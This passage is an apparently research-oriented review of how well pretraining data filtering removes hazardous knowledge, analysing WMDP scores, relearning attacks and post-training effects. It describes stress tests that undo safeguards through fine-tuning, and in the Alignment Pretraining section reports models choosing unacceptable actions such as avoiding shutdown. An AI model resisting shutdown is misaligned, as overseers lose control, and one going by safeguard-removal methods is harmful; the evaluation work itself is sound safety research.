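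People then rated the pictures. The filtered models produced the target less often, but they needed 12 queries to produce it on the smaller collection and 9 on the larger one, only a few more than the unfiltered models. An automated search for better prompts lowered these numbers to 9 and 7. After fine-tuning, the filtered model needed one more query than the unfiltered model on the smaller collection and the same number on the larger one.

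The share of pictures the filter missed may explain the lower counts on the larger collection just as well as the researchers' conclusion that filtering works less well as datasets grow. About 2% of the pictures left in the larger collection showed children, compared with 0.6% in the smaller one. Friedrich and colleagues found that an image model's output depends more on the share of such pictures than on their number.

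They conclude that filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and none to open models, whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune. The first conclusion fits the small number of extra queries. The second is slightly too strong, because even after fine-tuning, the children in the filtered models' pictures looked about three years older on average than those from the unfiltered models, down from more than seven years before fine-tuning. The query count doesn't reflect these differences, because any picture in which a rater was at least slightly confident of seeing the target counted as a success. Still, an obstacle that a short period of fine-tuning can remove gives little practical protection.

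Using glasses as a stand-in also limits what the experiment can show. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs and the real target is more complex, so a filter might work better or worse on the real target. The researchers point out that a high $Q$ would not prove that a defence is strong, because determined offenders may have plenty of time and computing power, although a low $Q$ is enough to show that it is weak. They also tested filtering alone, without the other safeguards that a closed service would have.

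To test whether a perfect filter would help, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have learned it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. With a scrambled name, it did so in 85 of 100, so the model was not relying on a hint in the original name.

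This result matters for any test that tries to bring back missing content by further training. A capable model can learn the content from new examples, so success does not show that it was there all along. The informative measure is how much training the model needs compared with one that never learned the content. O'Brien and colleagues made such comparisons with their biology filters. A model that recovers its knowledge after a few steps probably still had most of it. This seems to have been true of Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearned models, in which 75 steps of training on a small part of the forgotten material restored much of the rest.

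In the table below, "reference" means a model that never learned the content or, when testing the filtered model itself, a set of questions that are just as easy to guess but cover things the model cannot have learned. For relearning, "reference" means the time the model takes to learn comparable new material.

| Test | If the test finds the content | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, one per prompt | The model can produce it, whether from memory, inference or composition | It is uncommon on these prompts; the model may be hiding it or may never have learned it |
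| Repeated samples (leak@k or extra queries) | A score above the reference suggests knowledge that single answers miss | A score equal to the reference fits a model that never learned it; a much lower score suggests avoidance |
| Likelihood of a given text | A probability well above the reference suggests training on the text or a close copy | The model has probably not memorised this wording, but it may know the facts |
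| Activations | The information is present, but the model may be unable to use it | This method cannot read it; another method might |
| Relearning speed | Faster relearning than the reference suggests that traces remained | Equal speed fits a model that never learned it, but the model can still be taught |

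## Testing for missing knowledge in language models

Developers who filter a dangerous subject out of a language model's training data usually test the result with multiple-choice questions. They give the same questions to the filtered model and a matched model trained on unfiltered data, then compare the two models' accuracy.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to score than free text. Each question has one marked answer, so the tester doesn't need a judge. In free text, only an expert can tell whether a page of laboratory advice is correct, and a model that refuses or rambles may seem to lack knowledge it has. A model that knows nothing should score about 25% on questions with four options, which gives the tester a baseline. The format also suits models not yet trained to hold a conversation, because the tester only has to check which option the model assigns the highest probability to.

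A multiple-choice score is a narrow measure of how dangerous a model is. The model may guess an answer, or recognise one it couldn't have written. Factual knowledge is also only part of what a laboratory project requires. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used test, has these limitations by design. Specialists wrote its questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. For example, one question asks which of several gene-carrying viruses works in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

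### Anthropic's pairs and the relative score

In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered text about weapons of mass destruction out of the training data. They describe the size of their models only as "medium". On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%.

The team reports this as a reduction of 33%. That figure comes from a relative score, which first subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing. If $a_f$ and $a_u$ are the accuracies of the filtered and unfiltered models and $r$ is chance, then

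$$\text{score} = \frac{a_f - r}{a_u - r} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, so the filter removed a third of the advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since even with a perfect filter a model would score about 25% by guessing. Accuracy itself fell by 2.9 points, or about 9% of its original value, so a reader who sees only "33%" may overestimate the drop.

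Dividing by a number as small as 8.7 also magnifies errors. If the filtered model's accuracy is wrong by 0.4 points, the relative score changes by almost 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 on each accuracy but don't explain what kind of margin it is. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 22% to 44% if ±0.4 is a standard error, and about 28% to 39% if it is already a 95% margin.

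Both intervals are probably too narrow. A standard error of 0.4 points would normally require about 14,000 questions, and WMDP has fewer than 4,000. The margin may cover only some of the variation, such as how the score changes with the worked examples in the prompt. If it also leaves out differences between seeds, combining a standard deviation of 0.5 points for them with a standard error of 0.4 would widen the interval to between 16% and 51%. The team also tried several filter thresholds and reported this figure for the one it selected, so luck may have improved the result.

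A baseline this close to chance also limits the conclusion because the unfiltered model knew few of the answers to begin with. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. By this estimate, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The filter therefore prevented the model from learning about 4% of the answers, and a perfect filter could have prevented it from learning only about 12%. A larger model that knows half the answers might lose a greater or smaller share of them, and this experiment can't show which.

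At the selected threshold, the team found no significant drop in general knowledge, mathematics, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. For prose and code, it used a different relative score based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. This score is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so a score of 0.67 would mean that perplexity had risen by a third, which would be severe damage. A prose score slightly below 1 is therefore more worrying than the same score on the questions.

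### A better classifier and a worse filter

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful documents before training any models. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. The harmless examples were its answers to ordinary science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without the usual refusals.

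They ranked the classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have been too expensive, so the team used the small classifier alone in one filter and added Sonnet as a second step in another.

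The small classifier alone produced the 2.9-point drop. With Sonnet added, the filter slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions compared with no filtering. The team suspects that real web documents differ too much from the generated examples on which Sonnet had done well. If Sonnet reviewed only what the small classifier had flagged, as a second step usually does, it could only return documents to the training data. That would explain a smaller drop, but it would hardly explain a rise. The rise may be due to chance.

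A developer who relied on F1 would have had good reason to expect the two-step filter to work. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the harmful information it wanted to remove, but this checked only the filter's precision, not whether it had missed other harmful documents. The team found the problem only by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so a good score on labelled examples can't replace training both models.

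### The models and filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues started from a stronger baseline, tuning the training of their unfiltered model until it answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. They used the rest of their computing budget to train filtered versions. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

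The strong filter used only the blocklist of biological terms in both stages of training. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the last stage it removed a document only if the second classifier also flagged it, which lowered the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The team extracted the filter's blocklist from a collection of papers that WMDP's developers had marked as covering dangerous biology. Those developers had also used papers from that collection to write WMDP's questions, so a filter built this way may do better on WMDP than on other questions about dangerous biology.

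A model could also learn the answers to some of the questions from other sources. *SHRED* (2026), a study of unlearning, searched WMDP's collections for keywords from the correct answers. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences of wording. A model could therefore still score above chance even if the filter had removed every document in these collections.

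### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

O'Brien and colleagues report that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. That is higher than either filtered model's score on the full test and not far below the unfiltered model's 52.8%.

Researchers had noticed the problem earlier. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct 42% of the time and that "All of the above" is usually correct when it is an option. The study tested a small model, Gemma 2B, with the four options in all 24 possible orders. Gemma answered 172 questions correctly in every order. It still answered 39 of those correctly in every order when the researchers removed the question and left only the options.

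To remove questions that could be answered from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the options without the questions. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The researchers removed these 405 questions, which left 868.

The repair is incomplete, because the three models would still score 27% to 34% on the remaining questions without reading them, as calculated from the published figures. A filtered model that scores 34% on this version may therefore know very little about the subject.

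The repair may also have removed questions that do measure knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways of answering from the options alone. Suppose the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it knows that cans are recyclable.

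O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that guessing well on many of the 405 questions takes some knowledge of biology. The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on these questions and the model trained with the strong filter scored 49.1%, a gap of 24 points. On the 868 questions that remained, the gap was about 8 points. If a model needed only general test-taking tricks to answer the 405 questions, filtering out biology should hardly have affected its score on them.

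Shortcuts also affect the relative score, which treats 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing. If clever guessing had added three points to the accuracy of both Anthropic models, the points above 25% that were due to knowledge would have fallen from 5.7 to 2.8, by half instead of a third.

### Scoring each answer by its likelihood

In the second repaired version, the tester gives the model only the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, and counts the most probable as its choice. Because the model can't compare the options, it can't pick the one that stands out. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "All of the above" among the options, which left 1,076.

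A long answer is a product of more probabilities, so its total is usually lower. The team therefore averaged over tokens. For an answer $a$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and a question $q$, the score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has five tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The short answer has the higher total probability, 0.04 against about 0.01, but the long one has the higher average per token, so it is chosen. This correction could favour long answers, which are often the right ones in WMDP. But the model with the strong filter scored no better than chance, so favouring long answers can't have helped it much.

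### What the filters removed and what they left

The table gives accuracy on the three versions of the biology test and on three tests of retained capabilities. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, HellaSwag tests common sense, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects only.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
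| WMDP biology, shortcut questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, scored by likelihood | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Both filters clearly lowered the biology scores, but the size of the effect depends on the test. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full test, 42% after the repair, and all of it when the team scored answers by likelihood. The last result doesn't prove that the filtered model had no biology knowledge, because the same model scored higher when the prompt included the options. Perhaps it retained enough to rule out a wrong answer without being able to predict the right one.

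The ranking of the two filters also changes from test to test. With 868 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4.5 points between two equally good models, so the table is no evidence that either filter removes more knowledge.

The models mostly kept the capabilities that filtering was meant to preserve. The largest loss in the table was 1.7 points on MMLU with the strong filter, while the weak filter caused almost no loss. This may be because MMLU covers some biology, including virology, and the strong filter discarded more of the harmless biology text in the last stage of training.

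A filtered model could also have done badly because the filter had removed exam papers and left it unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on the repaired biology test, but the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the cause.

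### Prediction error instead of accuracy

Small models can score so close to chance that accuracy hides real differences between them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore measured how improbable the text of the correct answer was under each model, regardless of whether the model ranked that answer above the others. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, as Rathi and Radford had done, and trained filtered and unfiltered models at four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The filter removed documents, starting with the most medical, until a fifth of the text was gone.

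Filtering raised the error on correct medical answers by 1.2 to 1.4, depending on model size. It raised the error on biology answers by 0.3 to 0.5 and hardly changed it on other subjects. The measure is sensitive enough to show this pattern at every size. But the error could also rise because a filtered model assigns low probability to all medical wording, in wrong answers as well as right ones. Comparing the right answer with the wrong ones, as O'Brien and colleagues did, largely removes that effect.

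A tester can also measure how well each model predicts ordinary text on the removed subject, without asking it questions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this for models trained on Wikipedia. One of its filters removed only articles classified as biology, while a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

Prediction errors are hard to interpret on their own, so *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) converts them into amounts of training. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to predict a given kind of text as well as the fully trained filtered model does. A ratio of 1 means that filtering did not make the model worse at predicting that text, and a ratio of 0.1 means that the filtered model predicts it only as well as the unfiltered model did after a tenth of its training.

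In a trial with children's stories, the ratio was about 0.65 for a topic the filter had removed and 0.99 for one it had kept. The ratio for the removed topic was still fairly high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English. The same applies to virology, so a fairly low prediction error on a removed subject is weak evidence that the model knows the facts of that subject. In models with up to 5 billion parameters trained on realistic subjects, including virology and nuclear physics, filtering again affected the removed subjects much more than the retained ones.

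### How quickly the knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on papers about it. They gave the same training to models that had learned the biology from unfiltered data and then undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted material. The circuit-broken models regained the knowledge much sooner. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, which the team estimates is more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pre-training withstood.

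Another of their tests is better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. The team trained both the filtered models and the models with circuit breaking on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. General articles could hardly have taught a model the answers to specialised questions, so the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along.

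Relearning is harder to judge from the test scores because a model can get better at guessing without learning the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents full of false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit the shortcuts in the test.

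Two studies of unlearning give reason to doubt that a model has regained knowledge when its multiple-choice accuracy returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that further training restored a model's accuracy when the researchers scored the letter it chose, but less so when they scored the text of the answers. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. The longest option was correct for 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy returned and for one of the other seven. With so few questions, this only hints that some of the recovery came from guessing the longest option.

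Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the released *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model does not always relearn more slowly and can even relearn faster. This result concerns how fast the models learn after release, so it does not change the original finding that they differed in knowledge. But it makes slow relearning weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it first appeared, and developers can't assume that relearning will take at least 10,000 steps.

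Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed to train on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text. Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller and had trained on much less data, but the measure they used probably also contributes to the difference. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers from a few hundred pages, which lowers its prediction error long before it has learned many individual facts.

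The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, and a tester who reports that a model has "recovered" needs to name the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi combined the filter with repeated training against medical text, the required amount rose to about 2 million tokens, which is still tiny by the standards of pre-training.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of guessing by comparing models' predictions with laboratory measurements. They trained matched models of up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation between predictions and measurements by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements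 and barely changed it across 186 non-viral sets.

The filter's effect varied widely around this average, and most of the loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses. The unfiltered models were also best at predicting retrovirus sequences. For several other families, the filter made almost no difference, probably because the unfiltered models had little ability to predict those sequences. This resembles the difficulty with Anthropic's baseline, since a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned.

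Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is "not durable", while O'Brien and colleagues call their models highly resistant, mainly because they apply different standards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but argue that suitable training text is the greater obstacle, since WMDP's developers reportedly spent over $200,000 on their papers and questions. It is unclear how well someone could do with a smaller or poorer collection.

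Filtering may also work better for facts than for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that a filter can remove a precise fact about a virus because few documents contain it. Being abusive or complying with a harmful request requires no such precise knowledge, so a model can learn these tendencies from much of the remaining data. If they are right, this would help to explain why removing toxic text has had mixed results.

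### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it once someone provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a paper about dangerous biology. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered every question both with and without the abstract.

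The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The models altered by circuit breaking still failed, because that method interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model combined the two effects, but no combination of safeguards held up when the team both trained a model further and supplied the abstract.

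The result is also evidence about whether the filtered models had learned too little biology to understand the WMDP questions. A model must understand at least some of the vocabulary to find the right answer in an abstract. But the questions about the abstracts were designed to be easy, and a model could answer many of them by matching words in the question to words in the abstract.

Filtering may therefore offer little protection when a model is connected to a search engine and the dangerous information is easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model would then add little, since a person could use the search engine directly. A company that runs its model as a closed service could benefit from the model's ability to look up information, by keeping the removed material in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users.

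## From the test pair to the released model

Developers usually test a filter on models much smaller than the one they release. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2 × 10²² operations. Reflection AI's Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), which took roughly 150 times as much computation. Companies also put the model they release through several further rounds of training that the test pair may not have had. Both differences can change how effective a filter is.

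### Effective compute

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, using medicine as the harmless subject to remove. Larger models predict every kind of text better, so the same gap in prediction error can mean different things at different sizes. To compare models across sizes, they converted each gap into a difference in training compute.

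They plotted the unfiltered models' error on medical papers against the computation that each model had taken. This gives a curve, $L_u(C)$, for the error that an unfiltered model reaches with computation $C$. Suppose a filtered model that also took computation $C$ has an error of $L_f$. The curve shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. That smaller amount is the filtered model's effective compute, $C_{\text{eff}}$:

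$$L_u(C_{\text{eff}}) = L_f, \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{eff}}}$$

The slowdown is essentially the inverse of Roland and colleagues' compute ratio, so a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.03.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold when the filter removed whole documents and more than 7,000-fold when it replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. Both methods had a smaller effect in smaller models, probably because larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered data, while filtered data leaves them little to learn it from. If the trend continues, a small test pair will understate the filter's effect on a large model.

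The slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a much smaller difference in prediction error, because error falls slowly as computation rises, often roughly as a power law, $L_u(C) = aC^{-b}$ with a small $b$. The slowdown is then $(L_f/L_u)^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 0.05 (an invented value), the slowdown would be about 30 when the filtered model's error is 19% above the unfiltered model's, and about 7,000 when it is 56% above. A 1% mistake in measuring either error would change the slowdown by about a fifth.

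The figure also seems to lie outside the range the experiment covered. Rathi and Radford increased the training text along with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their largest model therefore took about 870 times as much computation as their smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would have about 22 million parameters, around a third of the smallest size they trained. The slowdown for document removal falls within that range, because a thirtieth of the computation corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters.

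Prediction error also favours token filtering, because token filtering stops the model from learning to predict the same words that the test scores. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on medical exam questions, and the filtered ones scored around chance on two sets. They had tried such questions on smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering made a difference. The evidence that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models therefore comes only from prediction error, while the exam results confirm an effect at the largest size.

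The largest models also answered common health questions, and a language model judged the answers. Rathi and Radford report in the text that token filtering made the answers 10 times less correct, but in a figure caption they give a drop of up to 20 times. The higher number may be for the better of their two token filtering methods. The discrepancy matters less than it seems because ratios become unstable when few answers are correct. If the unfiltered model answered 40% of questions correctly, for example, the filtered model would have answered 4% or 2% correctly. The number of correct answers from each model would resolve the discrepancy.

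By another measure, filtering is less effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. This held for both filtering and RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations, though RMU's protection weakened faster with size. At the largest size, undoing RMU took a thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing token removal, and two thirds as many as undoing document removal.

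Nobody knows whether the upward trend continues to the size of current products. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in the prompt. When they flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, in models of up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, which suggests that missed examples matter. They also labelled the data with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a company building the most capable model available could not do.

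A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, because a larger model can relearn much of what it needs from the remaining harmless text. In these experiments, the strictest filters still made the models somewhat worse at everything.

### Quality filters at larger scale

For some filters, the effect changes direction as computation grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied quality filters, which developers use to discard web pages that seem useless for training, such as very repetitive ones. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on every version, often with many passes through the data, and looked for the lowest prediction error each version could give.

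At 15 million parameters, the models trained on the raw sample performed worse than those trained on four of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw sample eventually outperformed those trained on any of the filtered versions. A developer who tested only the smallest pair would therefore conclude that filtering improves general performance, when it would reduce the performance of a much larger model trained for long enough.

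Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample. Random strings of letters did little lasting harm to large models, and web pages with shuffled word order even helped, probably because related words still appeared together.

Their result does not mean that companies should stop filtering for quality now. On the original sample, a one-billion-parameter model needed one pass through the raw data to overtake the same model trained on filtered data. When they increased the sample to 10 billion tokens, it needed about ten. For the whole collection of 240 trillion tokens, they project that training on raw data would give better results at around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. That projection extends a trend measured on samples at least 24,000 times smaller, so it could be far off.

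The result does not carry over directly to safety filters, which have a different aim. A quality filter should improve the model's performance on what the developer measures, whereas a filter for dangerous biology should reduce it in one area. If large models can learn from messy text that small ones can't use, they benefit less from a quality filter. A biology filter would have more learning to prevent, because a large model trained on unfiltered data could pick up virology from scattered and badly written sources. But a large model trained on filtered data could also learn more from whatever the filter missed.

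The study does suggest, though, that a filter's side effects could depend on model size. Losing the harmless text that a safety filter discards may not hurt a small model with plenty of other text, but it might hurt a large model that has to repeat its data many times. A developer who finds no loss of retained capabilities in a small pair should therefore test them again at a larger size. For image models, the only published hint about size is that tripling the size of Friedrich and colleagues' model barely changed the floor, which doesn't show whether size changes the filter's effect.

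### What survives later training

A company turns a pre-trained language model into a product through post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning and then preference training such as DPO. If post-training makes both models in a pair behave alike, the filter may have made no practical difference. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image models, most of the benefit of filtering disappeared.

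In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with text about AI. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model might learn from it that AI assistants behave this way. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. To train a filtered model of the same size, they used blocklists to remove discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents.

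The researchers trained two more models on the unfiltered data with about 1% invented documents added. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and choosing to behave well for the other. To test the models, the researchers used a language model to help write 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one unacceptable action, such as avoiding a shutdown. They based the invented documents on one group of these scenarios and held out the other. The table shows how often each model chose the unacceptable action before post-training.

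| Training data | Scenarios behind the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points in one group and 18 in the other, but adding good examples lowered it far more. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% hardly amounts to a preference for bad behaviour. The model may have had no firm expectation about what an AI assistant would do.

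Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the unacceptable choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so most of the effect of the added documents remained. These figures don't measure how much of the filter's 14-point effect remained.

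Before post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour did worse than the unfiltered model on the scenarios the documents were based on, but afterwards it unexpectedly did better. Li and colleagues saw the same reversal with posts from 4chan. A developer who compares models only before post-training could therefore choose the wrong dataset.

The results may not fully apply to a product. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than the behaviour in the scenarios. Training aimed at those scenarios might have removed more of the difference. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, and their error bars cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%,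 but it could more plausibly explain smaller effects, such as the rise from 45% to 51%.

Two models can also look alike after one stage of post-training and differ after the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already processed. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those replies. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

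At that stage the copies were within about a point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general knowledge. Lu and colleagues then gave all of them the same DPO training on ordinary preference data. The web-text copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety-text copy's fell by 24.0. The difference between the two declines ranged from 3.3 to 16.2 points across three test sets. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task had a similar effect. The copies trained on quality-filtered web text, mathematics, educational text or discussions of values gained little or no protection.

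Three repeats of fine-tuning, DPO and testing gave consistent results, but they don't show how much the result would vary if the team also repeated the last stretch of pre-training. The safety text had to come last, and the effect nearly disappeared when that text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, 500 million tokens of safety text would be too few.

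A strict filter for harmful content would probably have discarded much of this safety text, because it contains harmful requests and unsafe replies. The filtered model might then seem as safe as the unfiltered one after fine-tuning but lose more of its refusals during later training. To find out, a tester has to compare the two models after every stage of the product's post-training.

Running late experiments on copies of one model takes much less compute than training a pair from scratch. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only at the end of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, a model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end made the unacceptable choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout. Late experiments can't replace a test of a filter, though, because by then the model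 has already learned from the documents that the filter was supposed to remove.

### What developers publish

Reports on recent models describe filtering but give little information about its effect. The pre-training section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has one sentence on the filters, which are meant to keep test questions out of the data and to reduce unsafe output and recitation. The safety results compare the finished Gemma 4 models with earlier Gemma models and describe major improvements in every category. The models differ in architecture, training data and post-training, so nobody outside the company can tell what the filters contributed.

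Reflection AI says it removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and personal information from Beam's training data, and that it plans to add filters for individual harms. Its description of these safety filters includes no removal rates and no comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data. On a test of practical virology, Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts. This result matters for deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't show whether the filters worked, because they did not target biology.

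The company published a controlled comparison of two model sizes, giving the same safety training to a model with 100 billion parameters and one with 501 billion. On an early version of the company's test, the larger model refused about half as many harmless requests but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones. Size alone can therefore change how often a model refuses each kind of request, which is another reason not to assume that a small test pair's refusal rates will hold for the released model.

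OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* comes closer to a paired result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests.

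Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better than gpt-oss in biology. Before testing o4-mini, they trained it to stop refusing, using the same data they had used for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort its score. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, and the team concluded that the filtering had no substantial effect.

That conclusion is plausible, because a model can learn much from the half that remains. But o4-mini and gpt-oss are not a matched pair. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been stronger in biology, equal scores could hide a loss caused by the halving. The comparison also concerns the halved datasets rather than the filter for hazardous knowledge, which may have had a larger or smaller effect.

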